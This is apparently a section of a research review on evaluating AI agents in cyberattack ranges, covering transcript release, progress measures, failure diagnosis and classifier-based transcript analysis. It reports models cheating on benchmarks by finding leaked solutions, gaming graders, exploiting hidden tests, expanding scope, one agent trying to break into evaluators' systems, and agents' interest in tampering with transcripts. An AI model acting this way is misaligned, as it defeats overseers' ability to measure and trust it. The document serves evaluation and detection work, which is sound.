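Developers also have a commercial reason to protect a model's reasoning, because competitors can train a smaller model to imitate it. Mayoral-Vilches proposes training a smaller model this way on the CAI sessions that contain reasoning. An evaluator may therefore be allowed to read a model's raw reasoning but not to publish it.

The METR report on the Hugging Face attack is the clearest example of a developer restricting what is published. The private version for OpenAI had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased other excerpts in curly brackets and put angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of.

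The limit restricts how far readers can check Wijk and colleagues' conclusions, though it does not make them wrong. A paraphrase could easily lose the difference between an agent that wrote "this is out of scope" and one that wrote "this might be out of scope". Readers also can't tell how typical the thirty excerpts are of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had an understandable interest in protecting its model, but it was also the company under investigation, and the limit would protect it from some unwelcome scrutiny. There is no evidence that it used the limit that way. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

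Evaluators who use open-weight models avoid most of this problem.

#### Storage

Storage is the weakest of the usual reasons for not publishing such datasets. IARPA's GAMBiT and PsyberQuest datasets are both available online, though they take up about 38 GB and 50 GB per participant. Packet captures can still be large enough to discourage a release. The GAMBiT team put them online only for the first of its three experiments and supplies the others on request.

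Transcripts are usually much smaller, although the CAI logs average about 78 MB each. Many of the CAI logs probably save the whole conversation again with every model call, which Inspect's newer logs avoid.

### The case for release

Researchers need the data to check each other's analyses properly. Landauer and colleagues complain that studies of log analysis with language models often use private data, which makes their results hard to reproduce or compare. They tested a language model on their own data by asking it to identify the technique behind each attack step. Its answers were fully correct for about a third of the steps and adequate for another third. The researchers published the prompts and the model's responses, so others can check the answers they rated adequate.

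Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with the full set of Hugging Face transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI systems and expect that some errors remain. Other researchers might find those errors or notice behaviour the original team was not looking for. Several important claims about how agents cooperate and break rules depend on transcripts that very few people have read.

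Releasing these datasets could also help defenders, who need labelled examples to train and test detection software. Dijk and colleagues call the lack of high-quality data a major gap in research on automated defence. In LSPR24, the intrusion detection system Suricata raised many alerts when there was no malicious traffic, and they take this as a sign that defenders need better tools. They also warn that attacks in exercises are less subtle and less varied than real ones.

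A detector trained on LSPR24 learns the patterns of human attackers, and agents may leave different ones. For example, the agent in Acosta and colleagues' test sometimes repeated a scan whose result was still valid. If such habits are common, defenders could look for them, but they can't tell from human or scripted attacks whether the habits are common.

They would also need traces from several scaffolds. Mayoral-Vilches cites a study in which models trained on agents' trajectories did much worse after small changes to their tool-calling interface. A defensive model trained on one evaluator's logs could similarly fail on another's.

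The balance of benefit and risk depends on which records an evaluator releases. Labelled telemetry from a closed range is the easiest to justify releasing. Detection software needs it, it contains no raw reasoning, and an attacker can usually learn less from it than from a transcript. Evaluators would still have to check packet captures for attack code. Researchers need the transcript and the reasoning to check a claim about what an agent planned, but those are the records that developers have the most reasons to withhold.

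### Arrangements between secrecy and release

Outside researchers can read sensitive traces on the developer's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, and OpenAI chose the period to cover. The researchers read unredacted transcripts and interviewed staff, but could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the researchers could state at the top whether they thought anything important was missing.

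Wijk and colleagues originally planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI, with about 285 transcripts. After they raised questions about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied most of the remaining transcripts. It also gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000. Few university groups could pay that much, so transcripts may be of limited use to them without the means to analyse them.

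Researchers who work this way still depend on the company's goodwill. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. A review by another team with the same access would be a useful check, especially if METR had no part in choosing that team.

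Some data owners approve each recipient instead. Alias Robotics offers portions of the CAI Dataset to partner organisations and customers, which makes casual misuse harder but also lets the company choose who can test its claims. IARPA's *On-Range Cyber CogVuln Study*, another experiment on attackers' biases, uses a lighter version of this approach, in which researchers email the team to request the 60 GB of data. The team then knows who has the data without paying for supervised visits.

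Evaluators can also publish the range and let others generate their own records. Landauer and colleagues released their test network and attack scripts, so another team can repeat the same steps and should get very similar logs. Other teams can also run language models in Liu and colleagues' open ranges, but a new run will usually take a different course even with the same model and task. The model may also no longer be available. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face attack, so researchers can study those runs only through the saved records.

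## What do the records show about an agent that a score does not?

Evaluators have published work that uses saved records to answer four questions that a score leaves open: how far an agent got before it failed, why it failed, whether it earned its successes, and whether a defender would have noticed it. Some answers required people to read whole transcripts, while others came from a few numbers per run.

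### How far did the agent get?

"The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model had finished the attack before Mythos Preview, so every earlier model would have scored zero if only finished attacks counted. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps across AISI's ten attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

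AISI has since tested open-weight models on the same range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished one attempt in ten.

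| Model | Finished attempts | Average steps, all attempts | Average steps, unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | None reported | 11 | 11, if none finished |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | About 15 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | About 18 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over ten attempts. The three finished attempts account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. So when Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually did, and most of its lead comes from the attempts it finished. The range may have a hard stretch in the middle, after which a capable model can usually finish. Evaluators can't confirm this from averages, because two attempts that stop at steps 4 and 28 also average 16. They would need the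 list of completed steps for each attempt.

Completion counts from ten attempts are also imprecise. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, three more than the earlier version, and that GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap of three or more would occur about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test (a standard calculation for small counts). The later version also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished that range before.

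The "Cooling Tower" range also shows why it matters where an agent stops. It focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed the range, but AISI reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the model's skill at attacking industrial systems.

#### The effect of the token budget

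The number of steps an agent completes depends on how long it is allowed to work. AISI set a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. To check whether a model was still making progress at the limit, McFadyen and colleagues calculated the slope at the end of its progress curve:

*g* = (*y*(*T*) − *y*(*T*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here *T* is the token limit and *y*(*t*) is the average progress after *t* tokens, as a percentage. The result, *g*, is the gain from ten times as many tokens if the curve kept the same slope on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an agent has completed an average of 14 of 32 steps at 50 million tokens and 16 at 100 million. Its progress has risen from 43.75% to 50%, so *g* is 6.25 / 0.301, or about 21 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if *g* is below 1.

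Three of the five models analysed on "The Last Ones" were above that threshold, so their step counts probably understate what they could do with more tokens. The other two models' curves were flat, likely for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability at a low step count, while the later version of Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

In AISI's progress chart, the averages for three of the older models cover 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that. These averages can therefore jump or drop at that point even if no agent made any progress.

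A model can fail a task it is capable of solving because its token budget is too small. AISI also runs a suite of shorter tasks with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt within the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. When the log shows that a run stopped at its token limit, an evaluator can suspect that the budget caused the failure, but only a rerun with more tokens can confirm it.

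Repeated attempts can also show why an average score rises. A newer model may solve tasks that earlier models never could, or it may solve the same tasks more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved in both ways and used fewer output tokens on the tasks within their reach.

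Evaluators can make these findings without reading a transcript. They need only the outcome of each attempt and a list of completed steps with the token count at each, which takes up a few kilobytes. Storing that record costs far less than running the attempt, which AISI puts at about $85 for 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6.

But a list of steps can't explain why an agent stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI acknowledges that its progress curves don't show whether a model lacked the skill for a step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Evaluators could test this by starting a fresh attempt at the point where the model stalled. If it then completed the next step, it probably didn't stall for lack of skill. Otherwise, they have to look at what the agent did.

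### Why did it fail?

Singer, Lucas and colleagues did this by hand in *Incalmo* (2025). They built MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each, and tried existing agents on ten of them, usually five times per network. Nearly all the attempts failed. The best agent, ExpertPromptShell, was a language model with a shell and a prompt that the team had written with an expert's help. It obtained some of the target data in two of the ten networks.

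For each network, Singer and colleagues wrote a reference solution, which lists the tasks a successful attack requires and a correct way to do each one. They then went through the agents' logs. For ExpertPromptShell, they classified each task in the logs as relevant or irrelevant to the attack and checked whether the agent had done the relevant ones correctly.

Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of the tasks were irrelevant. The agent also carried out 6–41% of tasks incorrectly, which the paper describes as a percentage of relevant tasks in the text but of all tasks in a chart caption. Irrelevant work was the larger problem on either reading.

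Tasks are judged "irrelevant" with hindsight. If an agent tests a service that turns out to have no weakness, the task counts as irrelevant, but an expert who didn't know the network might well have tested it too. The share of irrelevant tasks in a skilled human's log would be a useful baseline. Other mistakes are harder to excuse, such as when PentestGPT, another of the agents, often tried to hide its tracks on its own machine. This kind of mistake isn't limited to language models. Caldera, an attack tool that doesn't use one, frequently attacked the machine it was running on.

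The logs also show how long an agent's history can grow. In one attempt, ExpertPromptShell ran 108 commands and ended with a history of 54,000 tokens, or 157,760 characters. A single command had returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths, about a fifth of the total. Singer and colleagues think such long histories probably made it harder for the models to keep to a plan. This is plausible for 2025 models, but the logs alone can't prove it. McFadyen and colleagues let histories grow to more than twice that length before compacting them.

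#### Testing the diagnosis

Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo to avoid these problems. The model picks broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry them out, so the model no longer writes shell commands. A separate database stores what the system has learned, so the model can look things up instead of keeping everything in its history. With the same model, Sonnet 4, Incalmo obtained at least one important asset in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 for ExpertPromptShell.

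This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because the team addressed the problems they had found in the logs and kept the model the same. It doesn't show which change mattered most. Incalmo's programs also contain expert knowledge that the model previously had to supply itself, so the 37 successes came from the whole system. Even Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model, succeeded in most of the networks with Incalmo.

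Incalmo also produces a different kind of transcript, in which the model's messages contain the tasks it chose but not the commands that carried them out. An analyst who wants to know what ran on the machines needs host telemetry or the logs from Incalmo's programs.

Agents that write their own commands have since improved. CAI, the framework behind the CAI Dataset, was one of the agents that failed in the 2025 tests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later used CAI for the attacking agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. In one-hour sessions on eight MHBench scenarios, it captured 67 of 164 flags (41%) and solved all the small and medium scenarios. The improvement can't be credited to the framework, because the two studies used different models and measures of success, but it suggests that newer agents need less of the help that Incalmo provided.

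#### Repetition and order

An analyst can find some failures without a reference solution. For example, counting identical tool calls reveals repetition. If an agent makes 500 calls with 380 distinct combinations of tool and inputs, the other 120 calls (24%) are repeats. Some repeats are sensible, since an agent has to keep checking on a long background job, and a second scan may find more after the agent gains access to a new account. The outputs help to distinguish useful repeats from wasted ones, because a repeated scan that returns something new was worth running.

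Checking only for identical submissions misses an agent that repeats an answer in different words. In their main experiments, which did not include the cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues had a second model compare the agent's submissions and end the run if at least three in a row meant the same thing.

The records also show the order in which an agent attempted its tasks. Irregular builds its scenarios around attack trees, diagrams that set out what each step depends on. By comparing the list of commands and results with such a tree, an evaluator can see that an agent attempted a step before it had what the step required, even though each command might look competent on its own.

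The causes of failure described so far differ in how much evidence they require.

| Cause | Cheapest useful record | What that record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token or time limit | The limit that stopped the run | Whether more time would have helped |
| Broken connection or tool | Error messages and end status | Faults that produced no error |
| Refusal | The model's replies | Whether a reworded prompt would have worked |
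| Irrelevant work | Commands and a reference solution | Whether the attempt was reasonable at the time |
| Incorrect execution | Commands, outputs and a reference solution | Failures that look like successes |
| Lost information | The input to each model call | Whether the model would have used it |
| Repetition | Tool calls and outputs | Why the agent repeated itself |
| Wrong order | Commands, outputs and an attack tree | Why the agent chose that order |

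Process-creation records could replace the transcript for part of this work, since they contain most of the commands. They don't contain the output, so an analyst could identify much of the irrelevant work but would often have to guess whether a relevant command had succeeded. Recorded reasoning would be most useful for the unanswered questions about why the agent acted as it did.

### Did the agent earn its score?

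Records can also lead evaluators to lower a score by showing that the agent cheated. Hamin and Edelman, in a review for CAISI, define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how evaluators have implemented it. The agent may find information that gives away the answer, which they call solution contamination, or satisfy the scoring program without doing the intended task, which they call grader gaming.

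CAISI used a language model to help search its old transcripts for both, and people confirmed each successful case. According to CAISI, the model received the original score and information about the intended solution along with the transcript. An unintended solution would be hard to recognise without that information.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of runs solved this way, at least |
|---|---|---|
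| Cybench | Found flags or published solutions online | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the target without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a proper repair | 0.2% |

#### What the percentages hide

The 0.3% figure is an average over many models, so the effect on a single model's score can be larger. CAISI found four such solutions on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Three improper solutions would add 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score if CAISI ran it once on each of the 40 tasks, or 1.5 points if it ran it five times on each. GPT-5 and o3 were also among the more capable models in the comparison, so cheating could exaggerate the gap between stronger and weaker models.

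On CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a particular known weakness in a server, and some tasks accept an unresponsive server as proof. Several models instead overwhelmed the server with data. The scoring program checked only the result, not how the agent achieved it. Flow records alone would probably have raised suspicion, because they include the amount of data sent.

Other cheating leaves nothing in the network records. CAISI accidentally left the solution to one Cybench task in a configuration file, and agents found it. A host record could show that an agent opened the file, but evaluators who don't know about the leak have no reason to look for it. The transcript shows the solution appearing in the agent's results before the agent has solved the task.

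CAISI also found that models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, every model tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but none succeeded, so a score would not show these attempts.

#### Counting attempts

AISI has measured attempts directly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses a different definition, under which an agent cheats if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, with 475 runs for the first of them:

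- GPT-5.4: 14.1%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. AISI saw no clear trend with capability. AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes, so AISI's much higher rates don't show that the newer models cheat more. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

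Some of these attempts would also show up in telemetry. In one run where AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. Network records are also good for detecting an agent that searches the internet during a test that is supposed to be offline. If the evaluators allow internet access, they need to know which pages the agent read, and they can't learn that from encrypted traffic.

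AISI also tried the much easier method of asking the agent, but models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Recorded reasoning often didn't help either. Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it reasons, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. The list of actions, read alongside the rules of the task, was therefore the most useful record for finding cheating.

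#### How much the score can change

The effect can be large in a single run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues would have scored the Dante run with the looked-up solutions at 70% if they had accepted every flag, but the flags they verified come to 52%. They also list "scope expansion" among their agents' unplanned behaviours. Counting flags or compromised machines is a poor way to detect scope expansion, because an agent can reach its targets and also go beyond them.

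The largest published effect comes from software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR detected more exploitation of tests by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold. The model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways.

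| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An agent's success rate depends on how evaluators count the attempts in which it cheated. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% if the evaluators leave them out.

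Counting the cheating attempts as failures measures what the agent achieved by permitted means. This may understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut. Leaving the attempts out amounts to assuming that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if agents cheat mostly when a task is too hard for them. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which made the confidence interval extremely wide. Counting the attempts as successes measures only whether the agent can get a pass, whether or not it cheats.

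METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The best remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. Until then, evaluators should publish the result under each treatment of cheating, which they can do only if the transcripts show which attempts involved it.

### Would a defender have noticed?

An agent can finish an undefended range even if it sets off many alerts. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, which UK AISI and CAISI caution makes it easier than a real network. Finishing the attack is therefore evidence that an agent can break into a weakly defended network, but not that it can do so undetected.

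Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defending agents to their ranges. On two MHBench networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag without a defender and no flags against the most effective defence. In a military scenario on a commercial range, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none when a defender was present. In a business scenario, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

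These effects are large, but they don't measure detection, because the defenders also hardened the machines, for example by tightening security settings. An attacker that captured nothing might have been caught, or it might have found the weaknesses already closed. To tell which happened, an analyst would need to match the defender's transcript and action times with the attacker's.

In the same study's business scenario, a small model called alias2-mini, acting as the defender, detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did in that role. But it did not replace the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

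Evaluators also can't tell from detection speed which actions exposed the attacker. For that, they need to know what share of the agent's actions raised an alert and how far the agent had got when the first alert was raised. Such figures are still rarely published for language-model agents. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges, which should make the figures easier to collect.

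Evaluators could roughly estimate how far an agent would get against active defenders from existing undefended runs, if they had saved the alerts. Suppose an agent completes one step every ten minutes and reaches step 16, and the first alert comes after 50 minutes. If defenders need 30 minutes to respond, they would stop the agent after about eight steps, half the number in its score. This assumes that the defenders believe the alert and that the agent would have behaved the same way in a defended network. An agent told to avoid detection might work more slowly and raise fewer alerts.

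The estimate requires only the alert log and the times of the completed steps, provided the agent is the only one active on the network. To learn which command caused the alert, an analyst has to match the alert with process records or the transcript.

#### Labelling actions with ATT&CK

Analysts often describe an attack using MITRE ATT&CK, which groups attackers' methods into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as learning about the network, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as listing the other machines. Two agents may use quite different commands to list the machines, but analysts would label both "Remote System Discovery".

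Labelling an agent's actions by technique lets evaluators compare different agents. If one agent uses 12 techniques and another uses 30, the second has probably tried a wider range of methods. Many detection rules refer to the same techniques, so an evaluator can also compare the techniques an agent used with those the network's rules cover, and see which ones the defenders would miss.

The labels discard a lot of information, as a few invented actions show.

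| What the agent did | ATT&CK technique | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Listed the files in a folder | File and Directory Discovery | Whether it found anything useful |
| Listed other machines on the network | Remote System Discovery | Whether it had already done so |
| Logged in with an employee's password | Valid Accounts | Where the password came from |
| Logged in to a second machine with the same password | Valid Accounts | Whether this gave it any new access |

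Suppose one agent lists the machines on the network, logs in to the file server with an employee's password and reaches the goal. Another lists the machines 50 times, logs in to the wrong server with the same password and gives up. A list of techniques could be identical for both, and counting how often each technique occurs would make the second agent look more active. An evaluator can also record the order, target and result of each technique, but that requires keeping most of the transcript.

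Actions with the same label can also differ in how visible they are. Logging in to one machine during office hours with an employee's password may attract no attention, while logging in to 50 machines within a minute probably would, and both count as Valid Accounts. Defenders' rules can therefore "cover" a technique without catching every use of it. When detection products raise a separate alert for each step, somebody also has to recognise that the alerts belong to one attack.

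Evaluators can often assign the technique labels from process-creation and log-in records, without a transcript. These records are less reliable when an agent does most of its work inside a script, because the script's name alone could fit almost any technique.

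## How are transcripts too long to read analysed?

Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack are millions of tokens long. Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 65 years of full-time work. Evaluators therefore have language models do most of the reading, and then have to find out how often the models are wrong.

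*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, describes the usual sequence. Analysts state a question, read some transcripts themselves, and write down what counts as an example of the behaviour they are looking for. They then have a language model look for examples and compare its answers with human labels. A model that sorts transcripts this way is a classifier, although a tool's documentation may call it a scanner or a judge.

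### Inspect Scout and Docent

Two tools, Inspect Scout and Docent, cover most of this sequence. AISI built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool, with the software developer Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it can run classifiers over thousands of transcripts in parallel and includes some ready-made ones, for example for refusals. The research lab Transluce makes Docent. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the user describes an analysis to a coding agent, which writes it as a script with two kinds of step. DQL steps are database queries that select or group transcripts, and Reading steps send each row of a query's result to a language model with a prompt. The Scout entries in the table come mainly from Meridian Labs' *Workflow*.

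| Task | Inspect Scout | Docent |
|---|---|---|
| Select transcripts | Filters by task, model and other fields; can copy the matches to a separate database | DQL step |
| Ask the question | A prompt with a set type of answer, such as yes/no or a number | The prompt and output format of a Reading step |
| Try it on a few | A limit on the number of transcripts, which analysts can raise without repeating finished ones | A limit in the query; unchanged steps reuse saved results |
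| Add human labels | Validation set: transcript identifiers and correct answers | Label set attached to runs |
| Measure errors | Balanced accuracy, precision, recall and F1 | Comparison with the label set |
| Read in context | Explanation with links to the messages it cites | Citations to passages, if the output format asks for them |

Docent makes a complicated analysis quick to set up, but a language model selects what other language models will read. A mistake in a query can leave out half the runs without producing an error message. A query also returns at most 10,000 rows, so covering as many transcripts as AISI scanned after its July incident (about 40,000) would take several queries. An analyst can catch both problems in seconds by comparing the number of rows returned with the number of runs expected.

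### Writing the rubric

"Can we trust this score?" is too broad for a classifier, whereas "Did the agent refuse any part of the task?" has an answer in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues use refusals as their worked example. Scores on a set of capture-the-flag tasks were lower than expected, and a few transcripts showed agents declining steps that they called too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some cases but missed refusals in other words. The team therefore gave a language model four categories:

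- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent still makes meaningful progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it never attempts the task

These definitions are the start of a rubric, the written standard that the classifier applies. A good rubric also gives examples of what does and doesn't belong in each category. People often recognise cheating but struggle to define it, and Transluce warns that language models interpret rubrics literally. Transluce no longer recommends writing rubrics by hand in Docent, because the coding agent now drafts the prompts, but the analyst still has to check that the draft describes the right behaviour.

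The definition of a behaviour can affect its reported percentage more than the classifier's mistakes do. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20% of the agents in their transcripts clearly showed interest in tampering with those transcripts. Earlier estimates of around 50% used laxer criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Both figures could be right, so such percentages are hard to interpret without the rubric.

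The refusal classifier sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, until the team explained its job more clearly in the prompt. Dubois and colleagues advise prompting the model to give an explanation before the category and to cite the relevant lines, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

A classifier may also need facts from outside the conversation, as in CAISI's search for cheating. Docent hides metadata by default, which can include the run's score and task details. Hiding it could help with some questions, because a model told that a run failed might look for faults.

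### Choosing what the model reads

Models often miss things in the middle of a long text, so analysts usually split a transcript into chunks or select certain types of message. With Docent, for example, they can send a model only the three messages on either side of an error. This takes little compute, but it can leave out the reason for an action, since an agent may act at message 900 on a plan it made at message 40. The refusal classifier read whole transcripts because an agent can refuse at first and comply later.

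*Transect* (2026) describes a tool built on Scout for very long runs. The tool uses a model to write an account of a run's phases, chunk by chunk. For helper agents, it takes at most 800 characters of the assigned task, and by default it seems to classify them without looking at what they did. That is adequate for showing what each helper was assigned, but a helper that strayed from its assignment could easily be misclassified.

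Analysts can save more money by filtering transcripts before using a model. For example, an analyst who suspects that agents looked up solutions could first select every run that used the internet. But transcripts that the filter drops are never classified, and any percentage applies only to those that remain. Wijk and colleagues found most of their transcripts by searching for the name of the agents' message board. Their 20% is therefore a share of agents that had come across the board, and the share among the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched could be very different.

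### Labelling a sample

People label some transcripts by hand to measure a classifier's errors. One careful person is enough for a factual question, such as whether a command succeeded, but for a judgement, such as whether an agent was being deceptive, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several people and measuring how often they agree. The labellers should not see the classifier's answers beforehand. They should read the transcript itself rather than a language model's summary, which may omit details they need.

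The sample must include transcripts that the classifier did not flag, or its misses will stay hidden. Sampling flagged transcripts at a higher rate is sensible because the behaviour is more common in them, but the analyst then has to correct for the difference in rates. Suppose a classifier flags 70 of 1,000 transcripts. People read all 70 and find 51 real cases, then read 70 of the other 930 and find one more. The second sample covered about one in 13 of the unflagged transcripts, so the one missed case represents about 13. The classifier therefore found an estimated 51 of 64 cases, or 80%. Without the correction, the estimate would be 51 of 52, or 98%.

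These measurements apply to one combination of model, prompt and rubric. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which used Scout to check whether models' answers followed from their reasoning, compared three models as the classifier and found that the choice mattered. It then used one classifier for all the models under test, to keep the measurements on the same scale. Even a single classifier can score agents unevenly, because models sometimes favour outputs from themselves or similar models, as Dubois and colleagues note. An analyst comparing two agents should therefore measure the classifier's errors separately for each.

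### Correcting a classifier's count

Sensitivity and specificity are enough to correct a classifier's count. Sensitivity, which Scout calls recall, is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it does not flag.

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 7% of transcripts. If the true rate is *r*, the flagged share *p* consists of real cases that the classifier found and false alarms:

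*p* = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *r* gives a formula that epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

*r* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above:

*r* = (0.07 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.78 ≈ 6.4%

In 1,000 transcripts, that means about 64 real cases. The classifier finds 51 of them, misses 13, and raises 19 false alarms. The corrected rate is close to the original 7% only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, which they would not do if the specificity were slightly different.

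| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 8.8% |
| 0.99 | 7.6% |
| 0.98 | 6.4% |
| 0.97 | 5.2% |
| 0.95 | 2.7% |
| 0.93 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.93, false alarms alone would account for all the flags. At a lower specificity, the formula gives a negative rate, so either the specificity is wrong for these transcripts or chance has distorted one of the numbers.

A small validation set can't show which row applies. If people label 200 transcripts without the behaviour and the classifier wrongly flags four, its measured specificity is 0.98, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 0.995. The true rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 8.2%, even if the other two numbers are exactly right, so reporting 6.4% without a range greatly overstates the precision of the estimate.

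#### Rare behaviour

Specificity matters most when the behaviour is rare, because nearly every transcript then lacks it and could be flagged by mistake. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain the behaviour, and the classifier finds 16 of them.

| Specificity | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 200 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 14% |
| 0.999 | 10 | 62% |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 94% |

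For the "alerting humans" search in the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues had a model search all their transcripts for agents that considered reporting the attack or other misconduct to a person. It returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. If each hit came from a different transcript, the search's specificity was at least 99.4%, even though about half of the hits were wrong.

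Scout's headline measure, balanced accuracy, is a poor guide here because it averages sensitivity and specificity. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 scores 0.89, and so does one with the two values swapped. On the 10,000 transcripts, the first would raise about 200 false alarms and the second about 2,000. Scout also reports recall (sensitivity), so an analyst can calculate the specificity by doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting the recall.

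To be 95% confident that a classifier's specificity is at least 0.999, people would have to label about 3,000 transcripts without the behaviour and find that the classifier flagged none of them. It is usually easier to have someone read every flagged passage in context, which removes most false alarms and makes the exact specificity unimportant. This does not catch the cases the classifier missed, and their number is hard to estimate because there are few known examples to test it on. Dubois and colleagues suggest searching a larger collection for more examples, or inventing some.

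### The METR and Redwood investigation

The best-documented use of these methods on cyber transcripts is the six-day investigation by Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI. They delegated most of the work to analysis agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which directed agents of their own. The API credits cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, because the agents went over the same material many times for different purposes.

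By the end, human reading time was a bigger obstacle than computing speed. OpenAI had raised the team's limit to 400 million tokens a minute, so if the transcripts averaged two million tokens each, a model could have read them all once in under seven minutes. But the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which three people could not read properly in the time they had.

#### Tracing messages to their authors

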